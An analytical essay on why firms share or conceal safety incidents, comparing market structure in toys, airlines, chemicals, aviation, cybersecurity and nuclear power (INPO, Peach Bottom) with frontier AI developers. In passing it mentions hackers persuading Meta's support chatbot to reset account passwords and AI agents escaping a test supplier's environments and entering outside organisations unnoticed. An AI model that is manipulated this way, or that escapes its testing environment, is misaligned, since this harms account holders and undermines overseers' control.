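Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, compared airlines and railroads, which have very different market structures. When an airline went bankrupt, the surviving airlines' shares rose, but when a railroad went bankrupt, the surviving railroads' shares fell. Cheng and McDonald attribute this to market structure. This may be because an airline can add flights on a bankrupt competitor's routes, while a railroad can't easily serve towns that its tracks don't reach. But with only two industries in the comparison, any other difference between them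 could explain the result equally well.

Bankruptcy is a much bigger event than a safety incident, and it may remove a competitor from the market. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects earlier estimates of how much a firm's share price falls when it announces various kinds of bad news. Lang and Stulz found that bankrupt firms lost 21.7%. Four studies of product recalls found losses between 0.36% and 0.69%. For data breaches, Malhotra and Malhotra (2011) found a loss of 0.78%, and Martin and colleagues (2017) found a loss of 0.29%, along with spillovers to other firms.

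Effects on competitors are hard to detect after ordinary safety news. In Lang and Stulz's study of bankruptcies, competitors lost about a twentieth as much, in percentage terms, as the bankrupt firms. If the same proportion held for a data breach that lowered the breached firm's share price by 0.5%, competitors would lose about 0.02%. If their shares typically move by 1% a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need roughly 7,500 separate breaches to distinguish the average effect from zero. Some competitors could also gain while others lose, which the average would not show.

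### Air crashes and market overlap

*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) separates rivals' gains from their losses by examining whether passengers respond to a crash by switching to another airline or by flying less. If passengers switch, airlines that serve many of the same markets as the airline that had the crash should benefit most. If passengers fly less, every airline should suffer, including those that never competed with it.

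For US crashes between 1978 and 1996, they related each surviving airline's abnormal return to its market overlap with the airline that crashed:

abnormal return = *a* + *b* × overlap.

The constant *a* is the effect on an airline with no overlap, so it measures contagion. The slope *b* measures the gain from switching. With invented values of −0.4% for *a* and 1.6% for *b*, an airline with an overlap of 10% loses about 0.2%, one with 25% has no change, and one with 50% gains 0.4%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

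Their measure also suggests why the number of firms can be misleading. An industry of 30 airlines might consist of 15 pairs, each flying its own routes, so a crash would give one competitor a large gain. In AI, the few frontier developers compete in largely the same markets, while the developer of an Icelandic transcription model may have no close competitor among thousands of others.

A crash becomes public whether or not the airline wants it to, so the share prices show how much a firm loses when people learn of an accident. A firm that volunteers the news may lose a different amount. Customers might give an AI developer credit for searching its own records and admitting what it found, and crash studies can't measure that effect.

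### The toy recalls of 2007

In 2007, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, many more than in earlier years. About half of the toy recalls involved lead, and 95% involved toys made in China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that the recalls reduced sales across the industry, including at manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

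The working paper, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), uses US sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. At Christmas 2007, manufacturers without a recall sold about 25% fewer of these toys than in earlier years. That figure is uncertain because toys go in and out of fashion and nobody knows what sales would have been without the recalls. Sales in the market as a whole fell 25% from 2006 after adjusting for sales at the start of each year, and 13% without the adjustment. Sales of books and video games did not fall, so a weak economy is an unlikely explanation.

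The effect of a recall on competitors depended on how similar their products were to the recalled ones. After RC2 recalled wooden trains based on the character Thomas the Tank Engine, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other manufacturers' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%. After Mattel recalled figures of Dora the Explorer, its sales of those figures fell by 53%, but sales of other manufacturers' Dora products, such as umbrellas and electronic learning toys, rose by more than 40%. Parents apparently avoided toys that resembled the recalled ones and bought different products with the same character.

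Among airlines, close competitors gained the most, while among toymakers the most similar products suffered. Part of the difference may be whom customers blame. Passengers can blame a crash on one airline's maintenance or pilots, but lead paint from Chinese factories was a problem with how nearly everyone made toys. Frontier developers compete closely and make similar products, so an incident at one could raise or lower the others' sales. The flaw in Irregular's tests is more like the lead paint than a crash because it affected several laboratories.

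Concentration alone doesn't explain these results. Contagion dominated in the toy industry, which is fairly dispersed. Mattel and Hasbro had about 30% of sales, and the third-largest firm had less than 4%. But the car industry has a few large manufacturers, and Freedman and colleagues mention studies in which demand also fell for other makers' cars of a similar size after a recall.

Publicity mattered too. Sales of the affected type of toy fell significantly, by about 35% on the working paper's estimates, after recalls that received more than 100 newspaper stories in a month. Freedman and colleagues found no effect for recalls with fewer than ten stories. All the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's. A well-known AI developer probably faces a similar penalty because it attracts more coverage, while most developers that release models could announce an incident without any newspaper coverage.

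Despite 12 recalls, Mattel's sales of infant and preschool toys fell by only 18%, because customers moved to its other types of toy. Tomy had no recalls, but it sold mostly preschool vehicles and lost more than the market average. An AI developer with many products may likewise lose less from its own incident than a specialised competitor does.

Share prices were much less informative. From late May to the end of 2007, the shares of toymakers with recalls fell by 25.6% and those of toymakers without recalls fell by 7.6%. But Freedman and colleagues found hardly any reaction to individual announcements. The average abnormal return over two days was −0.09% for the 13 recalls of 2007 that they could study, which could easily be chance. RC2's shares fell 9.1% more than predicted on the day of its September recall, but they seem to have recovered much of that within days. Freedman and colleagues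 conclude that investors gradually came to see a problem with the industry as a whole.

A study of 25 recall announcements from 2004 to 2007 could not isolate the effect of one firm's recall on another's shares, because 23 of them had another recall within the surrounding 21 days. Only Mattel's recall on 2 August 2007 was followed by a clear fall in competitors' shares, and one of those competitors, RC2, announced disappointing earnings the same day. The AI incidents have the same problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs nine days apart.

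### Whether firms in concentrated industries disclose less

If competitors gain more from disclosure in concentrated industries, firms there should be more reluctant to reveal useful information. *Industry Concentration and Corporate Disclosure Policy* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2014) tested this using US Census Bureau measures of concentration. Firms in more concentrated industries forecast their earnings less often and less far ahead, and analysts rated their disclosure lower. When these firms raised money, they preferred to sell shares privately, which requires less disclosure. Ali and colleagues suggest that these firms fear giving information to competitors.

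This is probably the most direct evidence that firms with few competitors tell the public less, but it concerns earnings forecasts, which can reveal where a firm sees profitable business and might help a competitor enter that market. An incident report reveals a weakness instead, and a competitor's engineers would mainly use it to fix the same fault in their own systems.

Besides having fewer firms, concentrated industries tend to have larger companies, and their products are often expensive to develop or subject to special regulation. Any of these differences could affect how much a firm discloses. Secrecy could also lead to concentration, if firms that keep their methods secret are more likely to dominate their industries. A better test would compare the same firms' disclosures before and after a merger or a new competitor changed the number of rivals, although mergers also change firms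 in other ways.

Market concentration depends on how evenly firms divide the market as well as on how many firms there are. The usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Six equal firms score 1,667 and thirty equal firms score 333. But if one of the thirty has half the market and the rest divide the other half equally, the score is 2,586, which is more concentrated than the industry with six equal firms. In Olson's terms, though, the largest of those thirty firms might have enough reason to share incident information even if no other firm did.

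### AI incidents and company filings

Listed companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, describing the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these warnings with what went wrong.

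The study uses 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and identifies the company that provided or deployed each AI system. It also uses 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident and each passage about AI in the filings to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

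For each incident, they then checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing. A general warning was enough. For example, Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a warning when its Bing chatbot later made things up in long conversations. Only 1,901 incidents involved a listed company with filings both before and after the incident.

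| | Company had warned of this type of risk before | Company had not warned before |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in the next filing** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **No warning in the next filing** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Disclosure varied greatly with the type of harm. Companies' filings covered 67% of system failures, where an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that companies disclose harms that somebody can make them pay for.

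Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote in their filings. In 23 of the 1,901 cases, the company revised its warning to refer to the product, technology or harm involved, and in 33 it reported the incident itself. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts. Meta had warned of problems with AI agents in January, and its next filing changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk.

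US law gives companies some reason to be vague. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors, and the SEC has settled such cases with Facebook and others. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a broad warning before anything goes wrong to a precise one afterwards.

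Warnings of this kind spread quickly. Among companies with a filing in force (between 240 and 316, depending on the quarter), 13% disclosed some AI harm at the end of 2022, 46% at the end of 2024 and 57% in the third quarter of 2026. All of these companies had been involved in at least one AI incident at some point, so the figures don't describe listed companies in general.

Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company starting to warn of a new type of risk, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous 12 months. They conclude that a company's warnings depend more on the risks people attribute to AI in general than on its own incidents. The 6% would be easier to interpret if compared with how often such incidents had recently occurred at companies that added no warning.

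Companies might instead have learned from incidents elsewhere. In 98% of the 972 cases, another company had recently had an incident of the same type. This is weak evidence of learning, because such incidents were so common that nearly any company on nearly any date would have had a recent example. To detect learning, researchers would need to check whether companies whose competitors had no incidents added fewer warnings, but the data included almost no such companies.

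The alternative is a common shock that prompts all companies to act at about the same time. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious candidate. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie, 2026) found that investors reacted within two weeks. Shares of firms with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those of well-rated firms, after allowing for how much the firms stood to gain from AI. The difference came mainly from ratings of social practices, particularly data privacy and security.

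The timing of the warnings also points to a common shock. Microsoft began warning of five types of AI risk in 2018, but by the end of 2022 no more than 5% of companies mentioned any one of them. If companies had been copying the first ones to warn, the warnings should have spread gradually over those four years.

Even with this timing, companies could still have copied each other's warnings after ChatGPT's release. More than a quarter of the new warnings appeared in the first quarter of 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues call this the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT, but many companies had also filed annual reports in early 2023, so lawyers had a year to read each other's wording. Companies may also have felt safer once others had warned of the same risks, which would fit Avin and colleagues' argument about reputation.

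An incident that affected only some companies would be a better test. For example, learning would be a more likely explanation than a general change of mood if Irregular's customers had added warnings about escaped agents after July 2026 and developers with other testing suppliers had not.

The study does not compare industries that have few firms with industries that have many. In its data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, had already warned of the relevant risk in 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. This difference may partly reflect what the eight companies sell rather than how open they are, because companies that supplied an AI system had warned of the risk more often (58%) than companies that only used one (24%).

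It also leaves out most of the relevant developers. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Share prices and the incidents of 2026

No event study of the summer 2026 incidents seems to have appeared by early December, and the two developers with the fullest public accounts were not publicly traded that summer. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, but its shares began trading only on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

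Private funding rounds are a poor substitute for stock prices in an event study, which can attribute a price change to an announcement only because it looks at a few days. OpenAI lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion by December because investors were less interested than it had hoped. The incidents may have contributed, but so may anything else investors learned in those months.

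Researchers could use the share prices of listed companies that own part of a developer. SoftBank's shares fell in June 2026 on reports that OpenAI, in which it has invested, might delay its listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). But some of these owners also compete with the developers they partly own. The Tech Portal puts Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each. An incident that cost Anthropic 3% of its value would cost Google about $3 billion as an owner, but might also bring new customers to its Gemini models. Both effects would probably be too small to distinguish from the daily share price movements of a company worth trillions.

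Google's incident is easier to study because its parent company, Alphabet, was already publicly traded. The event to study would be the Wall Street Journal's report, since Google confirmed the incidents only afterwards. The result would still apply to only one incident at a very large company whose main business is advertising.

Data on earlier AI incidents doesn't fill the gap. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US firms and found an average loss over three days of 21.04% for the firm and 0.13% for the financial industry. The firms' average loss is about as large as the usual loss from a bankruptcy and about 40 times the loss from a typical recall, but in such a small sample, a single firm with other troubles at the time could account for it. The industry's loss suggests weak contagion at most,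 and banks that use AI don't compete over the same things as companies that build it.

Jiang and colleagues (2026), whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk. This gives companies a reason to publish general warnings early. A small price reaction may therefore show only that investors expected trouble, even if customers did not.

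### Incidents that never become public

All these studies start from events that became public. If companies conceal their worst incidents, estimates based on share prices will understate what full disclosure would cost them. Suppose firms have 80 mild incidents that would each cost 0.5% of their value and 20 severe ones that would each cost 8%. All the mild incidents become public, but only five of the severe ones do. The average loss in the data is 0.9%, while the average if every incident became public would be 2%.

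Selective disclosure also affects comparisons between industries. Firms that expect competitors to gain a lot from an incident have the most reason to conceal it. If such firms are more common in concentrated industries, the incidents that become public there will be those that helped competitors least or that nobody could hide. An event study could then find similar effects in concentrated and dispersed industries even though the incentive to conceal differed greatly.

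Incident databases have a related weakness because they rely on news coverage. They cannot include a case like Anthropic's until the developer discloses it, since two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed.

Confidential sharing leaves even less evidence. When one developer warns five others about a fault, it makes no public announcement that could move share prices. If the others fix the fault in time, no incident enters a database. A company describes risks to investors in its filings but need not list what it told its competitors. Prices and filings would not show, for instance, whether the laboratories that Irregular notified also warned one another. Only the developers, or the staff of a body through which they share information, could provide that record.

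## Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and cybersecurity

Several older industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and cybersecurity, have bodies through which companies tell one another about accidents and near misses. These four industries differ in how many companies they have, how directly those companies compete, who can detect concealment and who can punish it.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

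In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission investigated and told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter government rules. Two months later, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, describes a surprising success for self-regulation.

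A later presidential commission, on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, wanted oil companies to copy parts of the system. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO at that time, when its members were 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

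Inspectors can look for faults without waiting for a plant's staff to report them. Inspectors who work at similar plants probably know where people tend to cut corners, and they return to their own plants having seen how another company operates. Inspections are therefore a way to share incident information as well as to check that companies are sharing it.

INPO posted useful lessons from its inspections on a private website for all members, without naming the inspected site. It also graded every site from 1 (the best) to 5, and once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% (seven to ten sites) received a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

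Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting is mandatory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The comparison is useful because the same company ran both, although any chairman would probably watch a reactor more closely than a coal plant.

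When a nuclear utility admitted a fault, it lost few customers and its rivals gained almost nothing. Many utilities were regional monopolies, so a household in Philadelphia could not switch to a company in Ohio because of a bad safety grade. But another meltdown anywhere might have closed plants everywhere. Utilities therefore had stronger reasons to share incident information than companies in most other industries have had.

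The industry's safety record improved. The oil spill commission reported fewer automatic reactor shutdowns and a radiation accident rate one-sixth of that in the 1980s. Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined it, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator also became stricter after the accident.

### The Peach Bottom case

The best-documented test of INPO's power was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a 12-page account of the case. On the company's behalf, Austin (1988) forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

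In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance at the plant was declining. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant the lowest grade. In April 1986, Pate met the company's top two executives about an incident in which operators had mishandled a control rod, which helps regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar incidents had already occurred at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them.

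After another early inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4. It had still not discovered the worst problem, which was that operators were sleeping on shift. Late that year, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management, got no result, and went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of the sleeping.

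The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate credited the engineers in his letter. The letter is probably better evidence, since Pate had every reason to credit INPO. Inspectors had seen for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but they probably didn't see operators sleeping on duty because their visits were scheduled. It took people who were there every night to reveal it.

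The company continued to hold back information after the shutdown. In May 1987, it told INPO that its own investigation had found allegations of sleeping or inattention against nearly every control room operator. By December, INPO was hearing that the misconduct had been worse. A member of an industry panel advising the company asked to see the investigation files, and the company refused to show them to INPO. Three days later, Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had a right to the facts. After a long conversation, the officer agreed to let one INPO manager read the files at the company's headquarters. They contained about seven inches of interview notes, one of which described everyone in the control room being asleep at the same time.

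Pate then asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Nearly all of that money went on changes to the plant and buying electricity elsewhere, but the figure also includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

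INPO had privately warned the company, which had only a few dozen peers, and the company had mostly become defensive. Its position changed when it could no longer run the plant without the NRC's permission. INPO still mattered then, because the NRC had to judge the company's recovery plan. Both INPO and a panel of industry experts it had assembled criticised the plan harshly.

### What made INPO's sanctions credible

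A utility that disliked its grade could in principle have left INPO, but its insurer made this very difficult. Owners of nuclear plants insure their property with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by its policyholders. The insurer requires each owner either to be an active member of INPO or to report promptly that it has left and show how it will arrange equally good oversight. By the time of the oil spill commission's report, no owner had left. The insurer may also look at INPO's grades, and it charges lower premiums for sites with good grades.

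A nuclear utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance as well as its access to lessons from other plants. Even if it could have learned those lessons from published summaries, it would still have risked losing its insurance.

A mutual insurer also gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety. If 26 equal owners insure one another and an accident costs the insurer $520 million, each owner bears $20 million. With 1,500 equal owners, each would bear about $350,000, and few would confront a careless company over that amount. Each owner might still pay as much in total, because more plants could have accidents, but would have little financial reason to pay attention to any single plant.

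*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurance made companies safer and cases in which it did not. An insured company has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract this by inspecting its customers, charging the careless ones more or refusing to cover them. But insurers that compete for business have sometimes set premiums too low, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. The nuclear owners' arrangement avoids some of these problems because an owner with a bad grade can't easily switch to a cheaper insurer. Trout favours a similar arrangement for catastrophic risks at a few large AI developers.

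The other support came from the NRC. INPO met NRC staff four times a year to discuss general trends, and told them about particular plants only if the problems were serious. If members had expected INPO to pass everything on, they would have had good reason to hide problems from its inspectors. At Peach Bottom, INPO asked the company to send its full account to the NRC only after three years of private warnings. INPO objected less to the company's problems than to its failure to deal with them, which may be why other members continued to let inspectors in.

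Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a presentation that listed grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the sources of INPO's accountability. He also stressed its independence from both its members and the regulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, and has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough.

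### Chemicals: many members, no outside checks

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. According to Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, such codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

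In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada. All of its roughly 180 members had to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but did not specify how much pollution a company had to prevent. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, which did not require an outside check. The association could expel members, but in the first ten years it never expelled one for breaking the codes.

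King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care made companies cleaner. They used data on toxic chemical emissions that US factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the participants owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared the participants with the other chemical companies.

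King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of spill that required an emergency report. One pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by their size.

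Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in one statistical model, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second model, which followed each company over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. The second model could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left after it began. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

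The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

Large companies, those with well-known names, and those that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. King and Lenox think that poor performers may have joined to hide their poor performance, because outsiders could not tell members that followed the codes from those that merely signed them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this as one of three general problems for such schemes. The others are that members may stop trying after joining, and that companies can benefit from the industry's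 better reputation without joining.

More honest reporting by members could explain some of the difference between them and non-members. If members measured their emissions more carefully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier relative to non-members than they were, just as a developer that shares most of its incidents can look less safe than one that conceals them. The study measured routine pollution, not what companies told one another. A member might have learned a great deal at the association's meetings about preventing explosions, yet emitted no less. King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to use as a measure.

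Others have judged the programme differently. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found that it suffered from collective action problems. The oil spill commission cited research that credited the programme's success to informal pressure from executives of leading firms on others to follow the codes. King and Lenox's evidence is stronger, at least on pollution, because they had a comparison group.

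They emphasise the lack of sanctions, not the number of members, in explaining the result, and note that competition law limits the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. Drawing on Rees, they list three differences between chemicals and nuclear power: INPO had fewer companies, regulation reduced competition among them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

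INPO's model would have required many more inspections in the chemical industry. INPO had to inspect 33 sites a year. Inspecting all the facilities in King and Lenox's data every two years would have meant about 1,800 inspections a year, or about 600 for the members' facilities alone. INPO's members paid according to how many reactors they owned, so a chemical industry program funded the same way could have had a budget that grew with the number of sites. But INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million per reactor. A reactor earns enough to pay that, but many chemical plants would not have earned enough, so in this respect the size of each site matters more than the number of companies.

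### Aviation: reports from individuals

Airlines often compete for the same passengers, and a crash at one can send customers to another, so they have more reason than nuclear utilities to keep quiet about near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff can send their own accounts to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the main reporting systems, so these reports do not depend on an airline deciding to share them.

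*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine US industries. It calls aviation's reporting system the gold standard among voluntary schemes run by a body other than the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the work to NASA. NASA has no power over airlines, which helped people trust it. It can guarantee anonymity to people who report and offer them some protection from liability.

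A pilot who reports a near miss does not lose ticket sales, and the airline may never learn who sent the report. Several people usually know about the same event. If two pilots and a controller all notice that two aircraft came too close, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 66%. If the legal protection covers only those who report, each also has a reason not to be the only one who stays silent.

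The number of airlines has little effect on how many reports pilots file, because an industry with four airlines could have as many pilots as one with 40. With fewer airlines, though, a rival could more easily guess which one a report came from, so NASA's promise of anonymity is probably harder to keep.

NASA's system does not penalize people for failing to report, and NASA cannot know how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim explain that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People will not report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation deals with this by dividing the work among several agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone, and it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. They are more willing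 to take part because they gain access to what the investigators find. A company that stays away loses that access, which is a mild form of exclusion.

Because crashes are so visible, airlines can hide only the events that come before them. Few AI incidents are as conspicuous as a crash.

### Cybersecurity: warnings about a common enemy

Companies in many sectors have also set up centres to exchange warnings about computer attacks. A company that reports an attack can blame a criminal, which should make sharing easier than it is for a company that caused its own accident. But a successful attack can still suggest that the company's defences were poor.

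In *Information-Sharing Challenges in an Intra-Sectorial Environment*, Siboni and Klein (2016) found that few organisations shared actively, and that what they shared fell short of their sectors' needs. They give the example of a gang that stole from cash machines in two operations. In the first, in December 2012, the gang withdrew $5 million from 4,500 machines. Investigators had details of the method almost immediately and discussed them with the banks that had lost money, but nobody warned other banks in a way that would have let them prepare. In the second operation, the gang took $40 million in 36,000 withdrawals.

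According to Siboni and Klein, companies fear that information they share will help competitors or damage their own image, doubt the quality of what they will receive, and resent participants that take information without giving any. Because these fears mostly concern other companies in the same sector, Siboni and Klein conclude that competition is a major obstacle. Sharing is particularly hard for companies that sell security products, because they compete on up-to-date knowledge of threats, while a bank competes mainly on other things.

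Even a small group of these companies can divide an industry. In October 2014, four security companies, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and Intel Security, announced a joint venture, the Cyber Threat Alliance, while Microsoft was promoting a similar scheme of its own. Siboni and Klein argue that such rival initiatives defeat their own purpose. Small pools may be easier to run, but their members learn less from one another. If ten companies each have one incident with a different lesson, each company receives nine lessons from a single pool, but only four if the companies split into two pools of five.

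Small groups can also worry competition authorities, because regular exchanges among a few large rivals look like the beginnings of a cartel. When a company that provides shared services to Israel's banks considered setting up a cybersecurity centre for the financial sector, it first applied to the country's antitrust authority. The centre eventually became part of the national cyber response team, but Siboni and Klein still expected free riding to be one of the centre's main challenges.

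A centre that only passes on what members send has no equivalent of INPO's inspectors, so a bank's silence is as hard to interpret as an AI developer's. Adding or removing a few members does not solve that problem.

### How much of the difference comes from numbers

The table compares the four industries in the periods described above.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
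| **Who takes part** | 26 utilities | About 180 companies | Individual staff at all airlines | From four companies to whole sectors |
| **Direct competition** | Low | Varies by product | High on shared routes | High among security companies |
| **How concealment comes to light** | Peer inspection, contractors' reports | Rarely, as companies assess themselves | Colleagues report; crashes are public | Rarely |
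| **Sanction** | Bad grade before peers, higher premiums, shutdown | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None for silence, but protection for those who report | Little beyond lost goodwill |
| **Who backs it** | Regulator and mutual insurer | Nobody at first | Regulator, with NASA as neutral host | Governments, mainly through encouragement |
| **Result** | Safety improved, but no comparison group | Members improved no faster than others | Wide trust in the system | Only partial sharing |

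Nuclear power, the industry with the fewest companies, did well at sharing incident information, and an industry with many companies did badly. But nuclear power also had the least competition, the most thorough inspections and the strongest outside backing. Any of these could explain its success, and four industries are too few to show which of them did. Comparisons within an industry, or between similar companies, are more informative.

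In the nuclear industry, having a small number of companies was clearly not enough to produce cooperation. Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility behaved like "an island unto itself", according to passages from Rees that the oil spill commission quotes. The accident did not suddenly reduce the number of utilities, yet within a year they had founded INPO, because each had become more afraid of an accident at another company's plant and they faced the prospect of much stricter regulation.

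Electric utilities also had a voluntary plan for storing the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations. Some of them, such as American Electric Power, also own reactors, so these were partly the same companies, with the same captive customers. This time they had no strong regulator behind them, because the Environmental Protection Agency had stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The failure suggests that having few competitors does not guarantee that utilities will police themselves effectively, though one failure does not prove that the plan made no difference.

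Finance is an even clearer example of a few companies operating without outside pressure. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest US investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The parallel is loose because the programme involved self-assessment rather than incident sharing. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how the nuclear and financial industries regulate risk, attribute the nuclear industry's relative success partly to INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives. They also warn that some mechanisms cannot be transferred between the two industries.

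The small number of nuclear companies helped INPO in ways that a regulator could not easily have replaced. Its president could gather every responsible chief executive in one room and discuss the seven to ten weakest sites by name. Executives who heard that another company was taking too many risks could offer to lend it experienced staff. If there had been 1,500 companies, most executives in the room would have known nothing about the plant under discussion and had little reason to care. The insurer's threat also depended on the owners knowing one another and on each having to pay a noticeable share of a large loss.

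The oil industry's response to Deepwater Horizon supports the same conclusion. Within months, four of the five largest oil companies had founded a joint company to contain future spills in the Gulf of Mexico and committed $1 billion to it. Many smaller producers worried about the cost and preferred a scheme with less capacity. Olson's theory predicts this, since the largest companies had the most to lose from another disaster. However, sharing equipment reveals much less about a company's mistakes than sharing an incident report does.

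The oil spill commission expected an oil industry version of INPO to be harder to create, because oil companies were more numerous and varied, used different technologies and had trade secrets to protect. There were also many more offshore operations than nuclear sites to inspect, so the commission expected inspections to start with the riskiest drilling. The number of exploratory rigs alone was similar to the number of nuclear sites. Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they have trade secrets like oil companies, compete like airlines, and have no mutual insurer that requires them to join a safety body.

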